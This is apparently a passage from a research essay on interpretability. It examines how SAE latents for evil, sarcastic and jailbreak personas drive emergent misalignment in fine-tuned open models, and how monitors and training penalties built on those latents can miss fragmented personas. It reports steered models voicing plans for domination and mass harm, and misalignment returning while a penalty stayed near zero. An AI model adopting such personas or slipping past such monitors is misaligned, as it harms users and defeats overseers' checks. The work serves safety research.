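They also tested whether evil directions are specific to one setting, by extracting them from descriptions of a character, from dialogue and from narration, and testing each on all three kinds of text. Most worked well outside their own setting. On a 100-point scale, the narration direction made dialogue 25.5 points more evil, compared with 18.8 for the dialogue direction. Only the dialogue direction's 3.7-point effect on narration was not statistically significant.

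OLMo therefore seems to represent something about evil that is common to different kinds of text. If GPT-4o does the same for sarcasm, the dictionary may have split one feature into separate latents for sarcastic advice, reports and fiction.

### An experiment with dictionary size

No published study appears to follow a persona latent across dictionary sizes in one model. The closest is perhaps Jiralerspong and Bricken's work on political latents. They kept the size of the crosscoder fixed but reserved 1%, 3% or 5% of its latents for Qwen alone. With 1%, they found one broad latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. With 3%, they also found a latent for Chinese foreign lending. With 5%, they trained three versions with different seeds, and each had the broad latent and two to five narrower ones.

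The broad latent remained, so this isn't feature splitting, although the narrower latents may have absorbed some of its cases. The narrower latents also differed between seeds, with Taiwan having its own latent in two of the three runs and the South China Sea in only one. Comparing autoencoders of different sizes therefore requires several seeds.

For GPT-4o, the experiment could go as follows:

1. Train SAEs with, say, 16,000, 130,000, one million and eight million latents on the same layer and text as the existing one, with several seeds for each size.
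2. Repeat the model diffing in each dictionary, so that the search doesn't assume that the same ten latents exist.
3. Record the latents' activations on text that crosses characters with settings. A villain, a mocker, a polite liar and a harmless nurse could each appear in fiction, news reports, advice columns and chats.
4. Match latents between sizes by how their energy is redistributed, and apply the criteria for a split, including the steering test.

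If the toxic and sarcastic latents are fragments of one persona, the small dictionaries should have a single latent whose energy goes to all of these latents in the larger dictionaries. If they are distinct characters, each should have its own latent from the smallest dictionary in which it appears. If they are combinations of parts, the small dictionaries should have general latents for sarcasm and for fiction, and the counterpart of #55 should take energy from both.

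The SAEs should also differ in the number of active latents per token, which was 64 in the existing SAE. If an SAE with 16,000 latents has a single latent for villains and mockers, that latent could be a mixture that formed because the SAE had too few latents to represent them separately. The steering test should show whether it is.

Such a series would take a lot of compute, since Wang and colleagues trained the existing SAE on 136 billion tokens. Only OpenAI has access to GPT-4o's activations, but other researchers could train a series on an open model in which they have already found persona latents. A first step that takes less compute would be to train a meta-SAE on the existing decoder directions, which needs only the SAE's weights. If #55 broke down into sarcasm and fiction, and #89 into sarcasm and advice, that would support the view that the latents are combinations of parts, although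 a persona split by setting could produce the same breakdown.

The largest dictionaries may be the most informative. If Peng and colleagues are right that lost broad latents return at larger sizes, a dictionary of eight million latents could again contain a general latent for sarcastic characters, alongside the narrower ones. That would be good evidence that GPT-4o has one sarcastic persona as well as variants of it.

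## Persona latents in models of different sizes

GPT-4o is a single model of unpublished size, so its persona latents can't show whether larger models divide a bad character more finely. A larger model might have room to represent a con man, a tyrant and a sadist separately, while a smaller one represents a single villain. Or the larger model might have a general representation of a villain that the smaller one lacks. Researchers have looked for persona latents in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and the results seem at first to support both ideas.

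### Llama and Qwen

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad medical advice. They had trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on both models. For each model, they averaged activations at the last token before the answer, subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's, and computed the cosine between this difference and every decoder direction. They then picked ten of the 200 closest latents by hand, using labels written by Claude and a steering test on 32 multiple-choice questions.

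One of the ten Llama latents, #87027, is most active on versions of the DAN jailbreak that tell the model to be evil. When Arditi and Chen steered Llama with this latent and offered it a wish, it generated a wish for a nuclear meltdown. Another, #16205, is active on descriptions of gaslighting and abusive relationships. Steering with it produced a plan to rule the world by controlling what people read and isolating anyone who disobeyed. Steering with a third produced absurd rather than cruel answers, including advice on making money that involved folding a paper clip 17 times.

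Qwen's ten include a latent for fictional villains such as Sauron, one for sadism and two for sarcasm. According to the labels, #94077 responds to mock enthusiasm and #31258 to a dismissive or passive-aggressive tone. These could be fragments of one sarcasm latent or two tones that Qwen represents separately. Llama's ten include no sarcasm latent, although its SAE has the same dictionary size and training data as Qwen's. The two models are nearly the same size, so something else must explain the difference, possibly just which latents looked interesting enough to include.

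No latent in either list has a cosine similarity above 0.14 with the shift. If the ten latents in each list were perpendicular to each other, they would account for about 11% of the shift in Llama and 9% in Qwen. Yet when Arditi and Chen set all ten to zero at a single layer, the fine-tuned models gave substantially fewer misaligned answers and stayed coherent. Some misalignment remained, so the ten latents aren't its only cause.

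When a commenter asked whether another training run would give different latents, Arditi and Chen fine-tuned each model with three random seeds. In Llama, 145 of the top 200 latents were the same in all three runs, including all ten of the selected latents. In Qwen, 158 were the same, but only five of the ten selected latents made the top 200 in every run. This is good evidence that fine-tuning strengthens much the same latents each time. Every run used the same SAE, so the experiment didn't test whether a second SAE would contain those latents.

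Many of the latents also rose after fine-tuning on good medical advice, though less than after bad advice. This surprised Arditi and Chen, who suggest, with "extremely low confidence", that the chat model normally suppresses these latents so strongly that any fine-tuning releases them a little. One of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment proposed in reply that narrow fine-tuning makes a model worse in general, including at knowing how an assistant should behave. In either case, comparing a fine-tuned model only with the original overstates how much of the rise is due to bad data.

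### Steering four open models

Vetter and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two copies of each model, one fine-tuned on bad advice about medicine, law or security and the other on good advice about the same field. They ranked latents by the difference between the copies, using Arditi and Chen's SAEs for Llama and Qwen, and Google's for Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. From the 200 latents that rose most in each field, they chose 25 to 39 per model, mainly by label, and steered aligned models with them. Of the 126 candidates, 25 caused misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.

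The table adds GPT-4o for comparison. The percentages are the highest rates of misaligned answers from steering with one latent.

| Model | Parameters | Dictionary size | SAE training data | Latents that caused misalignment | Strongest latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 131,072 | 70% pre-training text, 30% chats, 0.5% misaligned examples | 5 of 25 | Machiavellian strategist, 16% |
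| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 131,072 | same as Qwen2.5 | 4 of 33 | propagandistic praise, 25% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 131,072 | depends on version | 7 of 39 | megalomaniacal declarations, 36% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 262,144 | depends on version | 9 of 29 | harmful jailbreak persona, 62% |
| GPT-4o | not published | 2.1 million | pre-training text | ten kept from 1,000 | toxic persona (scored differently) |

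Google has released SAEs for both the base and chat versions of these Gemma models, and Vetter and colleagues name the release but don't say which version's SAEs they used. For Gemma 2, their main results list a different latent from the one in the table as the strongest, a latent for moralising about gender roles, at 35%. The slightly higher figure in the table comes from their appendix.

Gemma 3's strongest latent, #16410, is the one most like GPT-4o's toxic persona. It activates on attempts to make the assistant "uncensored" or "evil". When steered with it, the model calls itself a harmful assistant and proposes cruel plans, sometimes adding that they are hypothetical. Its 62% is well above 35%, the most that fine-tuning produced in the same model. Llama's strongest latent roughly matched fine-tuning, and Qwen's fell short of it.

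Gemma 2 has three latents of nearly equal strength, and they lead to different answers to the same prompt. One answer expresses a wish for the whole world to worship the model, another gives rules for men and women, and the third calls on people to join a collective struggle. Only the first answer sounds much like a villain, and even its latent could be for a grandiose tone.

Vetter and colleagues also steered Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2 with 50 random latents each from the same pool. The best rates averaged 0.06 to 0.20%, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for the chosen candidates. Choosing by label therefore works far better than chance, but it may still have missed some causal latents. The averages imply that no random latent in Llama or Gemma 2 got much above 3%. However, finding no causal latents in a sample of 50 is compatible with up to 6% of the remaining latents being causal. In a pool of 200,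 that would be nine or ten latents, more than the selection found in either model. Gemma 3 has no such baseline.

### Removing the misalignment again

Subtracting the latents from misaligned models gives a different ranking. In Gemma 3, subtracting #16410 cut misaligned answers from 35% to 5% after bad medical advice, but only from 25% to 16% after bad legal advice. Subtracting #6370, a latent for science fiction about artificial intelligence taking over, worked better in both cases, leaving 4% and 9%. Yet of the nine latents, #6370 caused the least misalignment, at just over 4%.

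A latent can thus be enough to make a model misbehave without being the main reason that a fine-tuned model does. Counting the latents that cause misalignment when added may therefore not show how many latents fine-tuning has spread it over. In Gemma 2, a single latent, for megalomaniacal declarations, did well both when added and when subtracted. Subtracting it left less than 1% of answers misaligned in all three fields, although the models trained on legal and security advice were still incoherent 13% of the time, about as often as before.

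Adding latents that fine-tuning had weakened worked about as well. Adding a latent for claims about the assistant's role reduced Llama's misalignment after fine-tuning on bad medical advice from 23% to under 2%, and adding one for polite expressions of uncertainty did much the same in Gemma 2. OpenAI found something similar with GPT-4o's assistant persona latent.

### The documents behind the latents

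To find out what text the latents respond to, Vetter and colleagues ranked one million web documents by each latent's average activation. The top-ranked documents for villain and domination latents covered relatively few topics, and many were descriptions of fictional characters on fan sites. Sarcasm latents were active on mockery and irony about almost anything, and for some of them no topic supplied more than a tenth of the top 1,000 documents. This suggests that villain latents respond to a type of character, while sarcasm latents respond to a manner of writing found across many topics.

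Fine-tuning a model on a latent's top documents raised that latent's activation in 21 of 23 cases. But it didn't make the models coherently misaligned, even when GPT-4o-mini first edited the documents into answers. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new questions and answers inspired by the documents, misalignment in Gemma 3 reached 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers inspired by random documents. The question-and-answer format or the model-written text must therefore matter, as well as the content.

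Examples derived from Gemma 3's latent #16410 also worked on Gemma 2, producing up to 10.8% misaligned answers, compared with at most 7.1% for examples derived from one of Gemma 2's own latents. Models of different sizes therefore seem to respond to similar villainous examples. The ranking could also help compare latents across models, because all four models processed the same documents. If the top documents for one Gemma 2 latent were divided among several Gemma 3 latents, that would suggest a split. Vetter and colleagues don't report how the top documents overlap between models.

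### What the counts can and can't show

Among the four open models, the strongest latent gets stronger with each increase in model size, and the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, has the most causal latents, at nine. Having nine causal latents suggests that the bad character is spread widely in that model, but the strongest latent reaches 62% and the next only 12.5%, which suggests that the character is concentrated in one.

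The first trend is weak. If every candidate were equally likely to work in every model, Gemma 3 would still have nine or more of the 25 successes about one time in 13. The count also depends on how strong an effect must be to count as a success. If a latent must produce at least 10% misaligned answers, six latents qualify in Gemma 2, five in Gemma 3, four in Qwen and two in Llama. At 15%, four qualify in Gemma 2, two each in Qwen and Llama, and one in Gemma 3.

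One can avoid choosing a cut-off by weighting each latent by its effect. If $r_i$ is the misalignment rate that latent *i* causes, an effective number of latents is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i r_i)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2}$$

which is 5 for five equally strong latents and close to 1 if one latent dominates. From Vetter and colleagues' figures, it is 4.8 for Qwen, 3.2 for Llama, 5.4 for Gemma 2 and 4.2 for Gemma 3. There is no trend with size.

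Even a clear trend would be hard to interpret, because Gemma 3 also has a dictionary twice as large as the others. Liu and Deng faced a similar problem when they compared a Llama SAE with 32,768 latents to a Gemma 2 one with 16,384. They note that splitting lowers the scores of individual latents, so fewer of them pass a fixed threshold. But splitting can also raise the count if the threshold is low enough. If two perpendicular latents replace one and contribute equally to its direction, each has a cosine of 0.71 with the original. The count then falls from one to none at a threshold of 0.8, but rises from one to two at a threshold of 0.6.

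The design of the SAE changed too. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Gemma 3 SAEs use Matryoshka training, which protects broad latents from splitting, while Arditi and Chen's SAEs do not. This alone might explain why Gemma 3 has one dominant jailbreak persona. Eight of its nine causal latents have index numbers below 33,000, in the first eighth of the dictionary, where we would expect about one by chance. If the numbers follow the nesting order, these are among the broadest latents in the dictionary. But broad latents are active more often, so a search for large rises in activation would favour them anyway.

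Selecting the latents adds further noise to comparisons between models. Arditi and Chen's ten latents for Qwen and Vetter and colleagues' five come from the same layer of the same SAE, but only one latent, #94077, is on both lists. The Llama lists agree better, with three of Vetter and colleagues' four latents among Arditi and Chen's ten. The two groups used different fine-tuning data and different tests. Because the same SAE can give lists as different as those for Qwen, a difference of a few latents between two models is weak evidence that the models themselves differ.

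### How SAE training data affects the count

Arditi and Chen included chats in their training data because they expected latents related to the assistant's character to be most common there. To test this choice, they trained three more SAEs on the same layer of Llama: one without the misaligned examples, one on chats alone and one on pre-training text alone. The SAE trained only on pre-training text seemed to yield substantially fewer latents relevant to misalignment. Leaving out the misaligned examples made little difference as long as the data included chats. Arditi and Chen describe these results as preliminary.

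Peng and colleagues' theory predicts something like this, because an SAE should first learn the features most common in its training text. Jailbreak attempts are common in chatbot conversations but rare on web pages. In their experiments on embedding models, SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared only 26 to 59% of their features.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a jailbreak persona appears in one chat in 1,000 but only one web page in a million. In a mixture of 30% chats and 70% web pages, it is about 300 times as common as in web text alone. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature falls as $i^{-1.5}$, the persona's rank is divided by $300^{2/3}$, or about 45. A feature ranked 1,000,000th in web text would rank about 22,000th in the mixture. An SAE with 131,072 latents might then have a latent for it, whereas one trained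 on web text would need to be many times larger.

Wang and colleagues may have found a toxic persona without any chat data because their dictionary is 16 times the size of Arditi and Chen's and they trained it on more than 200 times as many tokens. Among the open models, neither model size nor SAE training data fully explains which ones have latents for such personas. Three of Qwen's five causal latents respond to role-play or jailbreak personas, including one that responds specifically to a jailbreak called AIM. Three of Gemma 3's nine causal latents, one of Llama's four and none of Gemma 2's seven respond to role-play or jailbreak personas. The smallest model thus has as many of these latents as the largest, and Llama has fewer than Qwen although their SAEs had the same training data.

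### Separating model size from dictionary size

A better experiment would use several models from one family and train SAEs with several dictionary sizes on each. All the SAEs should have the same design, training text and number of active latents, and come from the same relative depth in the network. Comparing dictionaries within one model, as in the experiment already described for GPT-4o, would show the effect of dictionary size, while the effect of model size would show up across models with equally large dictionaries.

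If a larger model represents more features, a dictionary of the same size covers a smaller share of them and may miss some persona latents. Scaling the dictionary with activation width would again confound model size with dictionary size. It is therefore better to plot the number of persona latents against dictionary size for each model and compare the curves. If larger models divide a bad character more finely, their curves should level off at a higher count. If the curves level off at the same count but larger models need bigger dictionaries to reach it, model size affects only how large an SAE has to be. If no curve levels off, the count reflects the dictionary more than the model.

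Researchers have to search every model the same way, so they can't choose candidate latents by hand. They could steer with all of the top 200 latents in each dictionary, scaling the strength to the typical size of an activation. They should also fine-tune the models to similar rates of misalignment, since a badly misaligned model may have more latents whose activation rises.

Steering with one latent at a time can overcount personas. If one villain latent split into five with nearly parallel directions, each of the five could steer the model almost as well as the original, and the count would rise from one to five although the model still had one villain persona. Researchers should therefore also remove latents from the misaligned model, strongest first, and record how many it takes to halve the misalignment. They would still have to compare those latents' directions and steered answers to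 tell whether they represent separate personas.

Vetter and colleagues needed three to five hours to test one latent at one strength in Gemma 3 27B. At that speed, testing 200 latents at five strengths in each of four dictionaries would take 12,000 to 20,000 hours. Arditi and Chen's multiple-choice test is much faster because it only reads the probabilities of two answers, so it could narrow down the candidates first. It is a crude filter because a latent that makes the model prefer the letter A would also score well.

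### Public SAEs that allow the comparison

A comparison across model sizes could start with existing SAEs. Google DeepMind (2025) designed Gemma Scope 2 to cover the entire Gemma 3 family. AlphaNeural's *gemma scope* page reproduces Google's list of dictionaries for the older Gemma Scope release. The Qwen team describes a third collection in *Qwen-Scope* (2026).

| Collection | Model sizes | Dictionary sizes | What it can separate |
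|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | 270 million, 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion | about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million for each model | model size and dictionary size |
| Gemma Scope | 2, 9 and 27 billion | seven sizes from 16,000 to 1 million for the two smaller models, 131,000 for the largest | both for two models, model size alone for the third |
| Qwen-Scope | seven models from 1.7 to 35 billion | one size for each ordinary model, two for each mixture-of-experts model | model size in a few pairs |

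Gemma Scope 2 is the best fit because it offers four dictionary sizes for all five models at the same four relative depths, with about 10, 50 or 150 active latents. It includes the SAE that Vetter and colleagues used for Gemma 3 27B, so they could repeat their search in three other dictionaries for the same layer. The smallest models may be of limited use because their answers are less coherent, though other researchers have produced emergent misalignment in models with under a billion parameters.

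The collection's main drawback is that its SAEs are Matryoshka SAEs. McDougall and colleagues list feature splitting among the open problems that the collection might help with, and ask whether Matryoshka SAEs resolve it. If an experiment found no splitting of persona latents in these SAEs, ordinary SAEs might still split them. Only one combination of dictionary size and sparsity has repeat seeds, so chance differences between dictionaries would also be hard to rule out. Google made the chat versions by training the base SAEs further on answers that each Gemma model had written itself, so the training text differs somewhat between models, which is not the case for the base versions.

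The older Gemma Scope fills part of the gap because it predates Matryoshka SAEs. AlphaNeural lists all seven dictionary sizes at layer 12 of the 2-billion-parameter model and layer 20 of the 9-billion one. The largest model has a dictionary of 131,000 latents at layer 22. Researchers can therefore compare three model sizes using equally large dictionaries, each from a layer just under halfway through its network. The SAEs trained on base models would have to work on chat models, as Wang and colleagues' did on GPT-4o. Google also trained the smallest dictionaries on 4 billion tokens and the largest on 16 billion, which is a smaller confound.

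*a bunch of matryoshka saes*, a post on LessWrong, provides Matryoshka SAEs for every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models. Comparing them with the ordinary SAEs from Gemma Scope could show how much the Matryoshka design changes the number of persona latents.

In *Qwen-Scope*, the dictionaries for the ordinary models always have 16 times as many latents as the activations have dimensions. Dictionary size therefore grows with model size, from 32,000 to 80,000 latents, which confounds comparisons between models of different sizes. The mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on each token, have dictionaries of two sizes, but the larger dictionary also has twice as many active latents.

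Two pairs of models in the collection can still be used to compare model sizes with dictionary size held fixed, although each pair consists of a dense model and a mixture of experts. Qwen3-1.7B and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model have activations of the same width and SAEs with 32,000 latents, 50 of them active. The same is true of the 2- and 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models.

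## What splitting means for monitoring

Persona latents could be used in two kinds of monitor. The first compares a model before and after training. It averages each latent's activation over a fixed set of prompts and flags the new version if a persona latent's average has risen more than harmless training would explain. Wang and colleagues separated misaligned from aligned copies of GPT-4o in this way. The second watches single conversations and flags any in which a persona latent is unusually active. Splitting would affect the two monitors differently because the first averages over many situations, while a single conversation usually covers one.

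### A worked example

Suppose fine-tuning strengthens a persona and raises one latent's average activation by 0.8. Harmless fine-tuning also moves this average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the rise is 4 standard deviations.

If a larger dictionary replaces this latent with four that share the rise equally, each rises by 0.2. If the noise in each is independent and has a standard deviation of 0.1, that is a rise of only 2 standard deviations. Adding the four together recovers the full rise of 0.8, while the noise grows only to √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2, so the sum rises by 4 standard deviations. The last column of the table assumes normally distributed noise and an alarm at 3 standard deviations.

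| What the monitor reads | Rise | Noise | Rise in standard deviations | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original latent | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 84% |
| One of the four fragments | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 16% |
| All four fragments, each with its own alarm | 0.2 each | 0.1 each | 2 each | 50% for at least one |
| The sum of the four fragments | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 84% |

Lowering the threshold to 2 standard deviations would catch each fragment half the time. But normal noise exceeds that threshold 2.3% of the time, so 1,000 unaffected latents would produce about 23 false alarms. A reviewer would have about 25 flagged latents to check, including two real fragments. At 4 standard deviations, the same 1,000 latents would produce a false alarm in about one check in 30.

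The signal in each fragment weakens slowly as the number of fragments grows. With *n* equal fragments, and noise that shrinks in the same way, the signal in each is 4/√*n* standard deviations, so it takes 16 fragments to reduce it from 4 standard deviations to 1.

The benefit of summing the fragments depends on their noise being independent. If every pair of fragments has a noise correlation of *r*, the noise in the sum is 0.1 × √(4 + 12*r*). At *r* = 0.5 the signal in the sum is only 2.5 standard deviations, and at *r* = 1 the sum is no better than a single fragment. Some correlation is likely, since many latents related to misalignment also rise a little after training on good advice. Comparing the new model with a copy trained on good data, as Vetter and colleagues did, should remove much of this shared change.

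Monitoring the fragments one by one works worst when they share the rise equally. If the whole rise of 0.8 fell on one fragment, that fragment would rise by 8 standard deviations, twice as many as the original latent, and adding the other three would only add noise. Splitting can therefore help a monitor. For instance, villains in novels wouldn't add noise to a latent for villains in chats. When the noise is independent across latents, the best weight for each latent is its expected rise divided by the variance of its noise. A linear classifier can learn these weights, but it needs labelled examples.

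In a single conversation, one fragment may usually take most of the activation. If the fragments divide a villain persona by setting, a jailbreak would activate one of them about as strongly as it would have activated the broad latent. A monitor would then lose little by watching four latents instead of one, apart from some extra false alarms. False alarms matter more in monitoring than in a check after training because there are so many conversations. With a single latent and normal noise, a threshold of 2 standard deviations would flag about 23,000 of a million ordinary conversations, and a threshold of 4 would flag about 32.

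The check after training can also use more prompts. Four times as many would halve the noise from the choice of prompts. If that were the only noise, each fragment would be back at 4 standard deviations, but differences between training runs would remain.

### Fragments that nobody has identified

The sum only works if someone knows which latents to add. Adding all 1,004 latents in the example would give noise of about 3.2, so the signal would be only 0.25 standard deviations. Searching for the right group doesn't help either, because of the 41 billion possible groups of four among the 1,000 unaffected latents, about 1.3 million would reach 4 standard deviations by chance.

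The latents therefore have to be grouped using evidence other than the rise in activation being monitored. That evidence could be their decoder directions, their steering effects, or how the energy of a latent in a smaller dictionary is distributed among latents in a larger one. Another option is to find which latents rose in a model already known to be misaligned, then test those latents on new models. This last method is the easiest, but it finds the fragments that one kind of bad data strengthens, and a different kind might strengthen others.

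Missing one fragment of an evenly split persona weakens the after-training check only slightly. Three of the four fragments still add up to a rise of 0.6 with noise of 0.17, or 3.5 standard deviations. Absorption is a bigger problem for a monitor of conversations. Suppose a dictionary has a general villain latent and a specific latent for the DAN jailbreak, and the general latent no longer activates on DAN. A monitor that adds the general latent to every other villain latent on its list will still read zero in a DAN conversation if the DAN latent isn't on the list. The reading stays at zero however long the conversation is, so lowering the threshold can't help.

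One way to look for such gaps is to collect many kinds of villain and check which ones activate none of the latents on the list. A monitor could also bypass the encoder and read the activation along the general latent's decoder direction, which would make it a linear probe with a direction taken from an SAE. In the earlier example of "Lily", the activation was $w_1 + w_2$, where $w_1$ was the direction for female words. The latent for female words didn't activate, but the activation's component along $w_1$ was still 1. However, the probe would also pick up any other feature that overlaps with its direction, which the encoder would have filtered out.

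### Groups, broader latents and attribution

*Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) is the most direct test of a grouped monitor. Their monitor labels every token of an answer with one of seven business topics, such as legal or healthcare. It takes 150 latents from each of ten layers of a Gemma 3 model and passes them to a small network that processes the tokens in order. They trained the network only on synthetic conversations given to the model as input, but it also worked on answers the model generated. Inserting off-topic asides, removing topics or changing their order lowered the score by at most 5 points out of 100.

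Networks that took raw activations as input had to be several times larger to do as well, so the SAE's advantage was in network size rather than accuracy. The topics were also fixed in advance and had plenty of labelled text, which nobody has for a persona that hasn't been noticed yet. Still, the result shows that a monitor can use 1,500 latents without anyone deciding which of them are fragments of the same feature.

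Smaller dictionaries avoid some splitting but may merge villainous and mocking personas into one latent, which would make the monitor flag harmless satire. Matryoshka SAEs seem the better choice because they keep broad latents alongside narrow ones. But the evidence for them comes mostly from spelling, names and standard benchmarks, and nobody has shown that they keep a persona latent from splitting.

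Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make the broad latents more repeatable as well. They scored each latent by multiplying its activation by the slope of the model's prediction loss along its direction, and kept the smallest set that made up 90% of the total score. They then trained a new SAE with that set's encoder vectors frozen. After seven rounds, 197 latents from a dictionary of 65,000 had been kept in both of the last two selections.

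A monitor could reuse such a core of latents across dictionaries, but a persona latent might never be selected for it. Martin-Linares and Ling summarise each latent by a high percentile of its scores across tokens, such as the 99th. At the 99th percentile, a latent that is active on fewer than 1% of tokens scores zero, however important it is when a villain appears. To include persona latents this rare, the scoring would have to use text with many villains.

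Attribution can also target the bad behaviour itself, which is how Dupre la Tour and Mossing found the "provocative" latent. They expect broader training to increase attribution's advantage over ranking latents by their change in activation, because many more latents will then change for unrelated reasons. Attribution is a good way to choose candidate latents for a monitor, but each candidate still needs to be tested to see whether its activation predicts bad answers.

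### SAEs against probes

If the property to detect is known and labelled examples exist, the usual alternative to SAE features is a probe on the raw activations. Most comparisons favour the probe or find no difference. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues found no way to improve ordinary methods consistently by adding SAE latents. They focused on hard conditions, such as scarce data and wrong labels, where SAEs might have been expected to help.

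At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared an SAE with linear probes for detecting harmful intent in prompts. The linear probes did so much better that the researchers recommend them for low-compute monitoring of frontier models. But the SAE helped the researchers quickly find accidental patterns in the dataset, which they removed before training the linear probes, so it may have contributed to the probes' success.

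There are exceptions where SAE latents work better. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that look for personal data in the traffic of Rakuten's AI agents. Probes on SAE latents generalised from synthetic training data to real data much better than other probes did. This is a company's account of its own product, but the setting is realistic, and a persona monitor would also have to rely heavily on synthetic examples. Mallagundla and Patel cite another positive result, by Gallifant and colleagues, in which SAE latents beat raw activations at safety classification.

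Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to a broader conclusion from the Google DeepMind results. He argued that even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly into understandable parts might not give probes that generalise much better. That seems right, so poor results for SAE probes don't show that SAE latents misrepresent the model. But someone choosing a monitor for a known persona cares about the detection rate. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a discussion on LessWrong, similarly argues that the results matter a good deal to people who hoped for wider uses of SAEs, but little to those who use them only to discover features. It also says the comparison may be unfair, because testing every task at the same layer may hurt a probe on a few latents more than one that can use the whole activation.

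The comparison closest to persona monitoring is by Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They extracted directions for seven traits (honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence) from each of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every ten steps of fine-tuning, they measured how far the average activation on 115 neutral prompts had moved along each direction. A regression fitted on four datasets then predicted the rate of misaligned answers on three others. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if its measured rate was above 6%, as it was for 217 of the 468 test checkpoints.

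| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Main direction of movement within those seven | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| One "evil" trait direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the overall shift in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| SAE with 256 latents | 31.8% | 19.9% |

The table gives the best SAE version, and others missed up to 41.9%. The seven directions did much better, but they were compared with a weak SAE. It had 256 latents, far fewer than the thousands of entries in an activation and too few to separate overlapping features. Nghiem and colleagues also ran the shift in activations through the encoder, and Mayne and colleagues had found that the encoder's offsets dominate the result of this procedure. Nobody had chosen the latents by steering. Part of the directions' lead also came from a more flexible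 regression. With the simple linear regression that suited the SAE best, the directions missed 16.6% and flagged 21.1% of safe checkpoints. They have not yet been tested against a large dictionary with persona latents like #10.

Two fine-tuned copies of Llama had moved equally far along the main direction, but one gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the other 29.2%. Measuring seven directions instead of one distinguished them. Seven arbitrary directions weren't enough, since random ones missed 43.9% and directions for traits like humour and formality missed 36.9%. A monitor for emergent misalignment therefore seems to need to measure several relevant directions, whether or not they are fragments of one persona.

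Harmless training also moves activations. To address this, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned the models on reckless and on sensible answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, the sensible answers moved the activations 72% as far as the reckless ones, but the monitor predicted only 21% as much misalignment. Across all four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones.

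Nghiem and colleagues' monitor gave little advance warning. Across 24 dangerous runs, its alarm came before the misalignment rate crossed 6% in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. Latent #10's rise at 5% bad data was found by comparing finished models, so nobody knows whether the latent would give earlier warning than the trait directions within a single run. The monitor is useful mainly because it takes little compute to run at every checkpoint, so developers can save the more demanding behavioural tests for the checkpoints it flags.

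The monitor also depends on being fitted on examples of misalignment. When the researchers left all the harmful-advice datasets out of the fitting, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also left out the extreme-sports data, it missed 68%. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint without refitting and 16.4% after refitting on that model's own data. It failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, and was unreliable on them even after refitting. Using an SAE doesn't remove the need for examples, since Wang and colleagues also used known misaligned models in their search for features.

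### Penalising the latents during training

*BLOCK-EM* goes beyond watching the latents and tries to stop fine-tuning from using them. The researchers first chose 20 latents in Llama-3.1-8B by model diffing and steering, using a model fine-tuned on bad financial advice. They then added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{train}} + \lambda\,\text{mean}\Big[\sum_{i \in K^+} \max(0,\, f_i - f_i^{0})^2 + \sum_{i \in K^-} \max(0,\, f_i^{0} - f_i)^2\Big]$$

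Here $f_i$ is a latent's activation in the model under training, and $f_i^0$ is its activation in the original model on the same token. $K^+$ contains the latents whose activations had risen in the misaligned model, and $K^-$ contains those whose activations had fallen. The penalty is zero unless a latent moves in the direction associated with misalignment.

Across six kinds of bad training data, this cut misaligned answers by 93% on average. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models were only 4% worse at giving the narrow bad advice they were supposed to learn. Penalising 20 random latents had no effect, and penalising the 20 whose activation had changed most worked only partly, so the steering tests were worth running.

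Misalignment fell as the researchers penalised more of the 20 latents, with a sharp drop at about 13. Penalising only the three latents added between 10 and 13 did little, so the drop came from covering enough of the set. One villain persona split into about 13 fragments would produce this pattern, but so would several separate mechanisms, because training under a penalty pushes the model towards any route left open. The 13 is therefore better understood as the number of routes that had to be closed than as a count of fragments. A model trained without the penalty might rely on only one or two of them.

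Training for longer brought the misalignment back, even under strong penalties. After two passes through the financial data with λ = 3,000, about 32% of the model's answers were misaligned, although the penalty stayed close to zero throughout training. A monitor that read the same 20 latents on the training data would not have detected this. The researchers measured the penalty only on the training answers, so the latents may still have been active on the questions that brought out the misalignment.

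The misalignment was still detectable at the layer where the penalty applied. When the researchers replaced that layer's activation at each new token with the original model's, misaligned answers fell to 0%. They repeated the search on this model and found 20 latents that could still steer it, with a little over half the average effect of the first set. Penalising these together with the original ones, in a set of 100, kept misalignment lower during long training. It is unclear whether the new latents are further fragments of the same persona or a different way of being misaligned. Examining their decoder directions and steered answers would be a first step towards finding out.

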